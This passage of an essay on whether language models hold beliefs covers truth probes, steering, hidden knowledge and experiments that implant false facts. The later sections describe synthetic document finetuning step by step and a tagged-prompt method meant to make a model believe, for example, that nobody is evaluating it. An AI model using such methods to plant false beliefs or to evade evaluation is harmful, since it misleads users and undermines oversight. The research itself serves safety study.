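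The format of the text also affects how well truth directions carry over. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that they carried over well between short conversations that ended in a lie, but poorly to longer ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) had more success applying a probe trained on plain text to single statements in chat format. The probe ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 92 per cent of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99 per cent in Qwen 3 8B.

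The same study bears on whether such probes detect only what people believe. It trained another probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods that they did not. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the truth probe was not simply tracking what people of that era believed. However, the paper warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The result also does not rule out that they track what is presented as true in reliable texts today.

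### What steering leaves open

Mendozza and Søgaard's steering result shows that the directions they found can influence what a model does. It does not show that the model normally relies on them. A small example makes the difference clear. Suppose a model contains two numbers, u and z, each of which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The model answers "true" whenever the score

s = 2u + 0.1z

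is above zero. For a false statement the score is −2.1, and the model answers "false". A probe that reads only z will always be right. Now a researcher steers the model by adding 30 to z. The score rises to −2 + 2.9 = 0.9, and the model answers "true". The steering has worked, although z normally contributes only about 5 per cent of the score.

Researchers choose how hard to push the activations, and may push them much further than any ordinary text would. They can check for this by removing the direction. Setting z to zero leaves the score at −2, so the answer stays the same. But counting how many answers change can mislead here too. Removing u instead moves the score from −2 to −0.1, and the answer is still "false", even though u accounted for nearly all of the score. Researchers therefore need to measure how much the score changes.

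A better test replaces z with the value it has in an ordinary run on a true statement. The score then moves only from −2.1 to −1.9, which correctly suggests that z matters little. Marks and Tegmark used natural values when they moved activations from the run on the Toronto sentence into the run on the Chicago sentence. But they replaced all the activations at a given position and layer, so their result doesn't show that the truth direction caused the effect. Swapping only the component along the truth direction would come closer to showing that the model relies on that direction.

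More than one direction may also be effective. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) identified cones of directions that affect truth-related behaviour in several families of models. Success with one direction therefore doesn't show that a model's output depends on truth only, or even mainly, through that direction.

Even a direction that the model relies on may not function as a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four standards to representations of emotion and concludes that steering establishes only a "weak, role-neutral form of use". Steering also establishes no more than this for belief if its only effect is that the model labels a statement "true" instead of "false". A direction that merely made the word "true" more likely would have that effect, but it would not lead the model to recommend a newspaper in the rain, so the umbrella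 test is more demanding.

### From representation to belief

Goldstein and Levinstein use internal evidence to make a broader case than one based on a single tag for truth. They argue that language models meet each of the conditions that various theories place on mental representation. Two of these are the familiar conditions that a state must carry information and that it must affect behaviour. To support the second, they cite work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, produces its answers. When the model wrote poetry, features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line leading up to that word. The model also used the same features to represent a concept in English, French and Chinese.

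Another condition is that a system reasons with its representations roughly as people do. Here Goldstein and Levinstein draw on experiments with hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and produce a visible symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state and revise it with each new symbol. Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks of the type used for language models on such symbols and found that the networks' activations were arranged like these probabilities.

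*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports the same kind of arrangement in ordinary language models that were given the process only as a long sequence in their context window. The paper compares its probes with controls, including one that tests whether the activations carry only the probability of the next symbol. For one of the processes, a linear probe cannot distinguish the two explanations even in theory, and the probes showed no advantage there, as they should. "Belief state" is the paper's technical term for the probabilities of the process's hidden states. The result is good evidence that a model can represent uncertainty about something that never appears in its input, but it concerns an artificial process rather than facts such as the date of Elizabeth's death.

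Structural theories require the relations among representations to mirror those among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found such a pattern in Llama 2. When they projected the model's activations for place names onto suitable directions, the resulting positions reproduced much of the layout of the world.

Finally, teleosemantic theories say that what a state represents depends on what selection kept it for. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and natural selection kept it because it helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's weights in a similar way, because it keeps whatever reduces prediction errors. This adds to the case against Hofweber and colleagues' view that pretrained models have no beliefs, but selection alone does not settle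 what a model's states represent. Philosophers disagree about whether the toad's state represents flies or just small, dark, moving things, because the two went together while the state was evolving. In the same way, truth and what reliable texts accept went together in the training data, so training could have kept a model's state for tracking either one.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations, but not that they have beliefs, which on nearly every theory also require stable dispositions to act. They think models' behaviour in games suggests that such dispositions may exist, but they regard the evidence as inconclusive.

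Their project belongs to what the philosopher David Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, which describes a model in terms of its propositional attitudes. Friedman and Duede (2026) explain its appeal in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. People predict and influence one another by working out what others believe and want. If researchers could do the same for models, they might be better able to decide when to trust a model and how to change what it does.

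### Acceptance and fragments

Friedman and Duede object to the way researchers usually pursue this programme, which is to list the features of belief, find an internal state that has them, and conclude that the state is a belief. Other states may have the same features. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished belief from acceptance, which is treating a proposition as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. An engineer designing a bridge may calculate as if every lorry crossing it will be fully loaded. She doesn't believe this, but she accepts it because underestimating the load could kill people.

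Friedman and Duede point out that acceptances also guide behaviour, can be about any subject and have to be fairly coherent, since the engineer cannot assume full lorries on one page and empty ones on the next. Accuracy doesn't distinguish acceptance from belief either, at least on the statements researchers use to test it. People normally accept what they believe on settled matters, such as the year of Elizabeth's death. The two differ only when someone's purpose gives them a reason to treat as settled a question that the evidence leaves open, and standard sets of true and false statements contain no such cases.

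Herrmann and Levinstein could reply that an acceptance does not fully meet their standard of use, which requires a role appropriate for belief. The wording of the standard seems to support this reply. But they do not explain how to distinguish the role of a belief from that of an acceptance, and no steering experiment so far was designed to do so. The objection is therefore a stronger criticism of the tests than of the standards.

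A language model may well use a proposition without treating it as true, because much of what it does involves propositions it has been told to work with. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models a text in which Anna believes that a red cup is blue. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the actual cup. The paper traces this difference to how the model routes information over a slot that both answers share. So a researcher who finds a representation of "blue" in a model, and can change the model's answer by changing that representation, still has to find out whether the model treats "blue" as a fact or as Anna's opinion. Similarly, when a prompt asks a model to treat a proposition as settled, a researcher has to find out whether the model treats it as a fact or only as an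 assumption.

Friedman and Duede's other alternative is fragmentation, which they take from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. On this view, a mind may contain several bodies of belief, each active in different situations. Ben, the driver who forgets that the bridge is closed, would have one fragment that guides his complaints about the detour and another that guides his steering. Models sometimes show a similar pattern, as in the reversal curse, where a model that has learned that A is B can fail to say that B is A. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, also found that the directions researchers describe as showing a model's beliefs are sensitive to the preceding sentences.

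Fragmentation weakens the case for belief less than acceptance does, since a fragment can be a belief. However, it makes it harder to generalize from one context to all of them. If a state meets the four standards only when a prompt looks like a history quiz, then an instance of the model answering a quiz may believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, but this is not enough to say that the model believes it in general. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over the course of a conversation.

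Friedman and Duede conclude that research should begin with what models do in many different settings, and they suggest varying the training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and contents of the context window. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. This is a good argument for varying the context, but not for putting internal methods second, because researchers can run a probe in each of these settings. They probably have to do so to tell belief from acceptance.

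### Raising the stakes

Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances also vary with what is at stake. An experiment can therefore vary the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed. Suppose a model is helping in a restaurant kitchen, and a note from the cook says the sauce contains no peanuts. In one version of the prompt, the guest dislikes peanuts, and in the other, peanuts could kill her. The model can serve the dish or check the ingredients first.

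What the model does will not settle the matter. Say that its confidence that the sauce is free of peanuts is 0.95, that checking costs 1 unit, and that serving peanuts costs 10 units if the guest dislikes them and 1,000 if she is allergic. The expected cost of serving without checking is

0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the first guest, and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for the second.

A model with one steady belief should serve the first guest, for whom little is at stake, and check before serving the second, whose life is at stake. A model that accepts the cook's note for the first guest but not for the second will do the same.

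The two models should differ internally. If the candidate state is a belief, its reading should stay near 0.95 for both guests and fall when the prompt replaces the note with an ingredient list that includes peanut oil. If it is an acceptance, the reading should be close to 1 for the first guest and drop for the second, although the evidence hasn't changed. To look for a fragment, researchers would keep the evidence and the stakes the same and change the kind of task, for example from answering a question about the sauce to planning a menu. A state that guided the model in one task but not the other would be a fragment. Researchers should also measure the model's stated confidence and its choice in separate context windows, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) does, so that neither can affect the other.

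The main difficulty is that the prompts about the two guests contain different words, and probes are sensitive to context. A third version could make the guest dangerously allergic to shellfish instead. If the reading for peanuts also falls in that version, the probe is reacting to talk of danger rather than to what depends on the sauce. A suitable dataset would need many such matched prompts, on subjects where the probe is already known to work, and Friedman and Duede describe designing one as a research task in itself.

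## Answers a model holds but does not give

A model's outputs can also differ from what it represents on a plain factual question with nothing at stake. Kate, the examinee who panicked, had the date of Elizabeth's death in her memory but thought she was guessing when she wrote it down. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in language models. They use the term "hidden knowledge" for facts that researchers can read more accurately from a model's activations than from its outputs. Kate's case differs in that she did write 1603, whereas the models never produced some of the answers even in a thousand attempts.

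Earlier work had hinted at this. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used a probe to choose among several answers that a model had written to the same question. With Mistral 7B on trivia questions, the probe's choice was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. On questions that the model refused to answer, the figures were 28 per cent for the probe and 6 per cent for greedy decoding.

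Many earlier probes, however, classified statements one at a time. Gekhman and colleagues point out that such a probe might succeed by detecting how uncertain the model is, and that knowing one answer is wrong is not the same as knowing the right one. They therefore compared answers to the same question.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

On their definition, what a model knows depends on how one scores its answers. For each question, they form every pair of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one, and count the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

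K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can also use its activations. Suppose the question is when Elizabeth I died, and there are two correct answers and three incorrect ones, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Score from outputs | Score from activations |
|---|---|---|
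| 1603 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 24 March 1603 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1601 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 1613 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1610 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of correct and incorrect answers. In the scores from outputs, each correct answer scores higher than 1613 and 1610 but lower than 1601, so K is 4/6, or about 0.67. In the scores from activations, both correct answers score higher than all three incorrect ones, so K is 6/6, or 1. The internal K is 50 per cent higher than the external one. The model's most probable answer, 1601, is incorrect, so someone who looked only at that answer would have missed even the knowledge that shows in the output scores.

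A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if at least one internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to be due to chance. Nobody can try every external score, so a better way of questioning the model could still shrink any gap that is found.

### A thousand attempts at each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The answers are hard to guess and easy to check. For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more from its probability distribution. The reference answer did not come up for 64 per cent of questions, so they added it to those.

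Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of these judgments by hand. They estimated that between 91 and 100 per cent of the answers Qwen accepted were right, depending on the type of question.

The three external scores were the probability that the model would generate the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a linear probe. The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, but the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

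For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share was still 7.2 per cent after excluding questions where the model produced another correct answer or gave the reference answer a probability of 1 per cent or more.

One example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses". When asked to check answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the checking score in five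 and the probe in all eight.

The hidden information could also be used to improve accuracy. Greedy decoding answered 21 per cent of the questions correctly, and picking the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 24 per cent. It would have been 32 per cent if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. The models' failure to produce some correct answers at all therefore lowered accuracy by more than the probe's selection raised it.

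### Could the probe work out the answer itself?

A probe learns during its own training, so its success might reflect what it has learned instead of what the model holds. The researchers reduced this risk by removing overlapping questions from the training data. For marriages, they also made sure that no person asked about in training was an answer in the test, or vice versa, so the probe could not learn one spouse from a question about the other. The probe was also linear and had only 2,000 training questions, and it worked nearly as well with half as many. A classifier that simple, with no training example about the B58, could only get information about who makes it from the model.

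A probe trained on a model's right and wrong answers to different questions may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, regardless of which candidate answer it is given. This can happen because the model will mostly know the answers it got right and not know the others. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues trained on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one that the same model produced under more random sampling. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a related concern, that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness.

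These controls do not rule out cues in the wording of the answers. Every correct training answer exactly matched the dataset's own name for the person or company, while the incorrect ones came from very random sampling. A probe could learn to give higher scores to tidy, standard names, which would help it pick out a reference answer that the researchers had added. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the probe gave "Stellantis", also a tidy company name, almost the lowest possible score in the Volvo example. But the comparison did not include a classifier trained only on the text of the questions and answers, so it is hard to say how much the wording contributed.

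In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that when models wrote their own conclusions to logical arguments, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. In another experiment, models judged whether a given conclusion followed from its premises. The probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 per cent of the time, but a probe on the same model without the premises did so 82 per cent of the time. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with their roles swapped. The probe then scored 92 per cent with the premises and 59 per cent without them.

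They mainly challenge the word "hidden". The smallest model they tested, with 0.6 billion weights, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, although half of the conclusions did not. Yet its score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" by more for valid conclusions than for invalid ones in 89 per cent of comparisons, so its outputs already carried most of the information. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without using the model's activations. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe ranked conclusions less than one percentage point better than the outputs did.

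This explanation works less well for the factual questions. K compares answers to the same question, so a general bias towards "correct" raises every candidate's score without changing their ranking. Gekhman and colleagues' checking score already serves the same purpose as Villuri and colleagues' difference between "yes" and "no", and the probe still beat it. Recalling who makes a bus is also a different task from checking a logical argument. But the probe's advantage was only 14 per cent in Llama, and the checking score was the best external score throughout, so a model's written answer is a poor measure of what its outputs contain.

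Even if the probe relies only on the model's own information, it reads activations that the model computes after the researchers have supplied a candidate answer. This is closer to recognising a name on a list than to having it in mind. The result is good reason to think that Gemma's weights contain something that links the B58 to Volvo Buses, but it doesn't show whether any state representing Volvo Buses was active while the model was writing "BMW".

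### Can the model use the information?

*Inside-Out* did not steer the models, so it does not test whether they use the information the probe detects. Other experiments come closer to testing this by changing the conditions under which a model answers and checking whether it then gives the right answer.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether 13 models could recall the facts they had encoded. They gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and counted the fact as encoded if the model could then supply it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it without the text. Two of the questions asked for the fact in reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis first played. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts, but when they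 answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly 26 to 34 per cent.

Part of this gap may come from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent, even with no special problem of recall. But the definitions do not explain why nearly all the models recalled answers to reverse questions less often than answers to direct questions, yet did about as well or better on the reverse questions in multiple-choice tests. Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model can recall only in some contexts.

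Reasoning before answering can bring out correct answers that a model otherwise does not give. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, mostly on questions that require no chain of inference. On one set of hard questions, reasoning nearly doubled the share that Qwen3 32B answered correctly at least once in many attempts. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on those questions still rose from 21 to 26 per cent. The filler contains no facts, so the information behind the extra correct answers must already have been in the weights.

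Filler did not help as much as real reasoning. Much of the remaining gain seems to come from related facts the model recalls while reasoning. When the researchers gave Gemini a short list of these facts, excluding any that gave away the answer, it recovered most of the benefit with reasoning switched off. Models may not make the best use of reasoning to recall facts by default, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make them better at it.

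Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer even though it assigns substantial probability to the right one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer. In one case, the tokens that could begin a name for Saint Basil's Cathedral had a total probability of 0.50, split among "Saint", "St" and another token. The first token of "Moscow" had a probability of 0.31, more than any one of them, so the model produced it.

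In the nine instruction-tuned models studied, correct first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2 in 16 to 47 per cent of wrong answers, and the share was higher in larger models. These figures overstate how often the model had the answer, because in about four fifths of these cases it began with a correct first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is little evidence that the model had Smith in particular. Cases in which correct first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2 but the model chose a wrong one made up only 3 to 10 per cent of all errors.

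In a more direct test, reported in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on English questions whose answers had more than one token. But the first token is also a clue. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris.

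To separate recognition from guessing, the researchers paired questions that had the same type of answer. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's, matched for how probable the model had found them. They used only questions for which the correct token was not among the model's leading candidates. Four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of questions, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This modest preference appears in the models' own predictions, without a trained probe, but it was rarely enough for a model to find the answer unaided. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters, it usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the correct one.

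Together these experiments make it likely that models can use some of the facts they fail to state. They do not show that the models use the particular state that the probe read in *Inside-Out*, because showing that would require an intervention on that state. Evidence that a model can use a fact also weakens the case that only its activations contain it. If a new prompt brings out the fact, an external score based on that prompt can reveal it too, and by definition the fact no longer counts as hidden.

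"It knows but does not say" therefore covers two situations. A model may fail to give an answer in one setting but give it in another, which fits quite well with the capacity-tendency account of knowing. Alternatively, only a probe may be able to pick out the answer, in which case the model has information but has not shown that it can use it. Neither situation implies that the model is withholding the answer, because choosing tokens by probability can produce "BMW" without any aim of concealing "Volvo Buses".

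### What a missing answer shows

A wrong answer is stronger evidence against an internal representation in some models than in others. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, more than 70 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors concerned facts that it had encoded, so its errors were more often failures of recall than gaps in what it had stored. Gemma 3 1B had neither encoded nor learned to answer questions about 85 per cent of the facts. When a model that small gives the wrong date for Elizabeth's death, it probably hasn't stored the right one.

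Repeated failure is stronger evidence, but still not conclusive. In *Inside-Out*, all 1,000 attempts failed on 56 per cent of questions, yet the probe ranked the reference answer first on about one in six of these (9 per cent of all questions). Correct answers can also make a model seem to know more than it does. At least one sampled answer was correct for 44 per cent of questions, but the probe's top choice was correct for only 24 per cent, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the other correct answers may have been guesses. So silence or error is weak evidence that a representation is absent, and assertion is imperfect evidence that one is present. To make a good case that a model has no representation of the date, researchers would need to show that it fails even after reasoning, when given the first token and when choosing from a list, and that a well-controlled probe finds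 nothing either.

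## False facts trained into a model

A model that asserts a false claim cannot know it, because only truths can be known, but it may still believe it. Researchers can now choose a false claim and train a model to accept it. They then know where the claim came from, and they can compare the model with a copy that did not receive this training.

The main technique is synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on machine-written documents that all take the chosen claim to be true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to find out how deeply a model can believe such a claim. Their procedure has four steps:

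1. They write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. If the claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the description has Newton publishing this law in 1687. It also covers background and consequences, so that the documents will agree with one another.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then thinks up particular documents of each kind, writes them and revises them.
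3. The researchers put a short tag in front of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the finetuned model tends to bring up the claim when users ask about something else.
4. They train the model to predict the next token of all these texts, as in pretraining. They usually use 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens for one claim.

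The claim appears in documents rather than conversations, and nobody instructs the model to repeat it to users. If the model later relies on the claim to answer a question, it has carried the information over from a different kind of text.

When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model still asserted the claim about as often when asked directly, but it applied the claim much less often to questions that depended on it indirectly. So two models can give the same direct answer even though only one has connected the claim with the rest of what it has learned.

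### What the researchers tried to implant

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Nine were egregious, such as the cubic law of gravity and the claim that the Berlin Wall was a Western fabrication. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Five more concerned events before the model's training data ended, including a claim that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022. The last five concerned later events, so the model had no existing information for the training to overcome.

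They compared finetuning with two other methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions for each claim and used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they changed the weights of a single layer to link a subject with a new object, as one might link France with Rome instead of Paris as its capital. Editing did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest.

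The researchers measured what they call "belief depth", which has three parts. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that depend on it only indirectly. The second is robustness, or whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument. The third is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

| Test | Persuasive prompt | Synthetic document finetuning |
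|---|---|---|
| Tasks and estimates that depend on the claim | Usually applies it | Usually applies it |
| Warning that recent training was false | Often drops the claim | Mostly keeps it |
| Finding the error in a text that states the claim | Often finds it | Usually misses it, unless the claim is egregious |
| Four-turn debate with another model | Often gives way | Usually keeps the claim |
| Probe trained on ordinary facts | Mostly reads the claim as true | Mostly reads the claim as true |
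| Probe trained partly on implanted claims | Detects the falsehood | Misses only the most plausible claims |

Another model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded unclear answers from the results. This exclusion matters most for recent events, where the finetuned model declined to answer about 20 per cent of the direct questions and the original model about 50 per cent.

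### One claim under several tests

Researchers finetuned a model on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Under this law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth, when in reality it falls to a quarter. The finetuned model used the false law when it solved physics problems. The law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, as it should, because under a cubic law the slightest disturbance would send an orbiting planet spiralling into its star or away from it. These estimates are better evidence of belief than repeating the formula is, because the question did not mention the law.

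But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with it, the model could identify the law as false. Egregious claims also did badly when the model had to choose between the true and false accounts side by side. The model evidently still had enough correct physics to reject the claim, and used it only when the task involved criticism. This looks like the fragmentation that Friedman and Duede describe, with one body of information guiding calculation and another guiding criticism.

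Finetuning embedded the false claim about Kansas more deeply. Voters rejected the abortion amendment, with 59 per cent against it, but both the finetuned model and a model given a persuasive prompt answered that it had passed by 52 per cent to 48. The researchers then told each model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer according to what it really believed. The finetuned model repeated that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model answered that voters had defeated it. When asked for the error in an earlier answer, the finetuned model raised a minor point about the legal status of a six-week abortion ban, while the prompted model gave the real result, including the 59 per cent.

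Both models first gave the same fluent answer, so someone who had read only those answers could not have told the models apart. One could still produce the true result on request, while the other, as far as these tests showed, could not. An observer who said that both models knew how Kansas voted would have been wrong, because the answer was false, though one of the models may have believed it. An assertion alone therefore doesn't show which state produced it, and good evidence of a belief-like state doesn't have to be evidence of knowledge.

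I think the prompted model was only obeying its latest instruction. The warning gave it permission to ignore the earlier prompt, whereas the finetuned model had no such prompt to ignore. This supports the distinction, because if a model drops a claim as soon as it may ignore an instruction, it was probably only going along with the claim.

Slocum and colleagues also compared the finetuned model with one they had told to pretend the claim was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions. But when a false answer would have caused real harm, it went back to the truth much more often than the finetuned model, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff. This is roughly what one would expect if the pretending model had accepted the claim without believing it, since acceptance, unlike belief, varies with the stakes.

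### What the probes disagree about

For the first internal test, the researchers trained probes on 200 true and false statements about ordinary facts. An implanted claim passed only if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false. Claims implanted by prompting or finetuning mostly passed, except for the most egregious ones.

The prompted model succeeded here even though it easily gave up its claims, which suggests that the probe was partly detecting what is true according to the prompt, a possibility the estate agent example had already raised. The finetuned model's success is harder to explain this way because its prompt did not contain the claim. Unlike earlier tests of representation, it also gives researchers a case where they know that the model is wrong and how the error arose. But because all 40,000 documents treated the claim as true, the result does not distinguish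 truth from what texts treat as true.

In a stricter second test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had not trained it. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics to separate truth from falsehood, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe could now learn any signal that distinguished implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

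Slocum and colleagues take a high error rate by such probes as a sign that the model genuinely believes the claims. The claims that passed the strict test were also among those that conflicted least with what the model had already learned. Even before finetuning, its answers often agreed with the false versions of events after the cutoff. The probability the original model gave to a false answer on multiple-choice questions also predicted how well finetuning would work, explaining around 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures.

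Failing the strict test does not show that the model disbelieves an implanted claim either, because the probe seems to have relied partly on features for whether something is normal or surprising, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe also relied on a feature for hypothetical scenarios. This is a bigger problem for the view that the model believes the claims, because it suggests that the model may represent some of them in a similar way to suppositions.

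### Putting the false fact in the prompt

Finetuning a new model for every claim is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact appears inside a special tag. They want to use this in safety testing, for example to make a model believe that nobody is evaluating it.

For each training fact, the researchers generated a few hundred documents that assume it is true. They placed the fact inside the tag, followed it with one of the documents, and trained the model to predict the document. Because they repeated this with many different facts, the model could learn the general rule that text following the tag treats the tag's contents as true. Some of the facts were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The researchers also added ordinary requests with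 no tag, an empty tag or an unrelated fact, to teach the model to leave out facts that were irrelevant to the request.

A further test used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and facts it had not seen in training. An answer counted only if it used the fact and did not cite the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. On questions about consequences and on estimates, the trained model also scored close to a model given ordinary synthetic document finetuning, except for events after the cutoff.

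Part of the increase comes from the rule that excludes answers mentioning the fact's source. In another comparison, the original model acted on the tagged fact in 30 per cent of answers, but in only 8 per cent without mentioning the source. After training, a larger model with 27 billion weights acted on the fact in about 90 per cent of answers, but in at most 20 per cent without mentioning the source. Mentioning a source doesn't rule out belief, since people often believe what they cite. But Sutradhar and Roger have some reason to exclude these answers, because a model that keeps referring to "the provided facts" may well be following an instruction.

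To make the model mention the tag less often, the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded it for using the fact without naming its source, even in its reasoning. They acknowledge that this might teach a model to stop mentioning the tag without making it believe the fact any more strongly.

Pushback from users is a better test because the reward did not cover it directly. A user first asked whether a tagged fact was accurate, then told the model to reconsider, and finally said that authoritative references stated the opposite. On 80 facts, the original model still asserted the fact at the end of 0.6 per cent of conversations. The trained model did so in 47 per cent, and in 55 per cent after reinforcement learning. This is far better than plain prompting, but models finetuned on a particular fact kept asserting it more often.

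The researchers also examined the models' activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely in the output. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. The trained model averaged about 0.01 for both.

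The trained models seem to accept the tagged fact as true, but the training may instead have suppressed the signs of doubt. When the researchers put false statements in the prompt without the tag, the trained models produced far fewer words for falsity than the original did, about 0.3 compared with 1.7. Before reinforcement learning, the number of these words in the model's answers did not predict which facts it would keep asserting after pushback (the correlation was 0.03). The lens showed almost no doubt, yet the model gave up its claim in about half the conversations.

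If a model does believe the claim in the tag, only that instance has the belief, whereas finetuning on one fact changes every instance and can change more than the intended belief. After such finetuning, models gave invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, an average probability of 0.34 of being real, compared with 0.01 for the original model and 0.12 for the model trained with tags. Some of what looks like belief in one false claim may therefore be a greater tendency to accept unfamiliar things as real.

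### Belief or stubbornness

Both studies count it as evidence of belief if a model keeps its claim when challenged. But beliefs should yield to good evidence, so a model that never gave way would be an unusual believer. Whether persistence is evidence of belief must therefore depend partly on how good the challenge is.

Suppose a model's confidence that the Kansas amendment passed is 0.95, which makes the odds 19 to 1. A user tells it to reconsider. If users say this after 60 per cent of wrong answers and 30 per cent of right ones, the odds fall to

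19 × 0.30/0.60 = 9.5 to 1,

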